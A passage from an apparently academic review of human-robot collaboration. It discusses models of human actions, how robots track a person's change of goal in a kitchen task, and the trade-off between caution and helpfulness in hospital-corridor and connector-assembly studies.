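| Some less good actions too ($T = 0.3$) | 79% | 81% | 38 minutes |
| A still wider range ($T = 0.5$) | 87% | 75% | 108 minutes |

People often forgot to pick up a component. They would walk to a device, find that they couldn't repair it and go back to the toolbox. A person who chose only the best actions would never do this, so the narrow model didn't allow for it. The robot using that model got stuck repeating itself, and the round failed. The robots with wider models could usually recover, though nobody had programmed them to expect forgotten components. None of the ten players chose the robot with the narrow model as the one they felt most comfortable with.

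The gap between 16% and about 80% is convincing even with ten players, but the gap between 81% and 75% isn't, though it fits the idea that a model can be too wide as well as too narrow. The widest model did best with simulated people partly because their behaviour came from the same formula as the model, with the same temperature. The real players could also see the whole grid, which the modelled person couldn't. Generating the human model took most of the computing time, and a ward has many more states than the grid, so it would be hard to prepare a model this way for a ward.

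### Following a change of mind

A person who goes back for a component is still working toward the same goal. When someone switches goals, the robot also has to decide which of their earlier actions still matter. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *I've Changed My Mind*, using the kind of turn-taking kitchen in which they later studied goals that share their first steps.

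The robot keeps up to three possible selections of the person's past actions and adds each new action to all of them. If at least one selection still fits a known way of making a recipe, the robot assumes that the goal hasn't changed. Otherwise, it infers that the goal has changed and drops past actions, starting with those that appear in the fewest recipes, until the rest fit with the latest action. For example, someone who planned a berry smoothie might put yogurt in a glass instead of the blender. Turning on the blender no longer matters, but the berries are still useful for a fruit parfait.

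The robot then steers the person towards revealing actions, as in the later kitchen study. Ghose and colleagues compared the method with three others:

- a recursive Bayesian method, which allows for a change of goal at each step but relies on recent actions and only watches
- their earlier method of steering people to critical decision points, which assumes a fixed goal
- a method that chooses actions for the information they yield, which also assumes a fixed goal.

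The 30 recipes gave 870 pairs of first and second goals. A meal took 28.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake, and could take up to twice as long if the robot never helped. Some simulated people kept one goal and others switched once. A third group switched once and also made a mistake with probability 0.1 at each step.

When people switched goals, the new method stopped making wrong guesses earlier than any of the others and was right more of the time. It added few extra steps with any of the three groups. With people who kept their goal, it settled on the right recipe at about the same point as the recursive Bayesian method, so allowing for a switch did little harm. In a single demonstration with a real robot arm and a researcher playing the person, the new method quickly recognised the switch to a parfait, while the recursive Bayesian method had difficulty until the final step.

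The method needs a complete list of goals. If someone began a dish that wasn't on the list, the robot might treat this as a change of mind, drop past actions until the remaining ones fitted a listed recipe, and then help with that recipe. The method also took 2 to 5 seconds to choose each action on a powerful graphics card, which is acceptable between steps of a recipe but too slow when a nurse is walking towards the robot.

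### The cost of caution

A robot that no longer trusts its model can default to avoiding the person, but in the corridor example this earns nothing if the nurse came for the bed or needs a supply. Suppose the robot suspects that passing nurses glance at it with probability 0.6, not 0.2 as its model assumes. Acting on glances is worth 3.19 if the model is right and 1.27 if the suspicion is right, while always avoiding is worth 2.4 either way. The robot should therefore keep acting on glances unless it puts the probability that its model is wrong above 41%.

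Avoiding people loses more value when more of them want help. If half the nurses came for the bed, 30% were passing and 20% needed a supply, always avoiding would be worth 1.2, compared with 3.8 for always collaborating.

*Hierarchical Intention Tracking with Switching Trees for Real-Time Adaptation* (Huang, Mun and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of how much such errors matter with real people. In its assembly experiment, a person lined up four pairs of electrical connectors and a robot arm pushed each pair together. The robot couldn't tell when a push had failed, so the person had to guide its arm back by hand. By the reward test, all four versions of the robot were collaborating, but one kept its distance from the person's hand and couldn't accept guidance. Another moved only when the person guided it. The other two switched between working alone and accepting guidance, and one of these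 also checked whether it had misread the person. If the person's hand moved away towards another part, that version stopped approaching and went back to work.

| Robot | Failed assemblies per trial | Average time | Energy the person used to guide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps its distance | 1.84 | 103 s | – |
| Moves only when guided | 0 | 64 s | 31.8 J |
| Switches | 0 | 171 s | 13.4 J |
| Switches and checks | 0 | 167 s | 8.9 J |

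Ten people worked with all four robots and rated their satisfaction with the one that kept its distance at 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.9 for the one that switched and checked. They felt slightly safer with the distant robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. The number of failures depended partly on the experiment's design, because the researchers added random errors to the robot's pushes and the distant robot had only one attempt at each pair. Its time of 103 seconds also excludes repairing its mistakes. The experiment still shows that a robot can risk mistakenly offering help if it withdraws the offer quickly.

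Keeping clear of a person is not always safe either. If a robot predicts that the nurse could go anywhere, it may find no permitted path and stop where it blocks the supply room door, as the freezing-robot argument suggests.

Designers can make the robot's caution adjustable. *A unified decision model for Bayesian ambiguity and non-affine statistics* includes a parameter for how much a decision-maker fears that its model is wrong. The corridor robot could similarly guard against glance probabilities among passing nurses up to a set limit. With the limit at 0.3 it would still collaborate after a glance, but with a limit above 0.36 it never would. The robot can also rely less on knowing the person's goal. In *Maximal Adaptation, Minimal Guidance* (2025), a robot and a person have separate tasks, and neither knows the other's. The robot adapts its plan to what it sees the person do and uses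 any help they give unintentionally. It has to recognise when the tasks conflict so badly that it can no longer count on such help.

A robot can lower its confidence in one part of a model without lowering it in the rest. If it has stopped relying on glances, it may still interpret a reach for the supply shelf correctly. Waiting for a reach was worth 0.71, so ignoring glances and watching for reaches would yield 3.11 before subtracting the penalty for the delay. That is almost as much as the 3.19 that the robot had expected from glances. A single confidence value can't support this choice, because it falls in the same way whichever part of the model is wrong.
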